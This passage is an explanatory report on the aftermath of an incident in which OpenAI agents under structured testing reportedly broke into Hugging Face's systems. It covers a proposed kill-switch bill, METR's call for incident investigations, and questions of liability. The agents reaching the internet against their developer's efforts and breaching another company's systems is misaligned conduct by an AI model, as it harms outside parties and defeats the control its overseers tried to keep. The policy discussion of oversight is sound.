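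The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress on 23 July, cites the break-in as an example of the danger. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that the bill would require large developers to be able to suspend or shut down their most powerful models on the order of the Secretary of Homeland Security. Developers would also have to report a short list of events, such as ten or more deaths or $100 million in damage, but only if these happened outside structured testing. OpenAI's agents were in a structured test, so the reporting requirement would probably not have applied to the break-in.

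METR wants developers to go further than these laws require. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR is asking them to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the investigation. The log would also have to accept reports from affected services to cover harm that developers miss.

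It is still unclear who is liable. Schneier, a security expert, asks why the authorities aren't charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the law that Amazon used against Perplexity. Perplexity's successful defence is less help to OpenAI, because the Ninth Circuit treated Comet as the customer's tool, and no customer was directing OpenAI's agents in July. Intent is the harder question, because the law covers intentional access and OpenAI was trying to keep its agents off the internet. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, as strongly believing that OpenAI had no malicious intent.

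California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*). OpenAI can answer that the agents used flaws nobody had known about. Hugging Face's logs can show what the agents did, but OpenAI's own alerts of 27 June and 5 July are likely to be better evidence of whether the company could have foreseen the attack.
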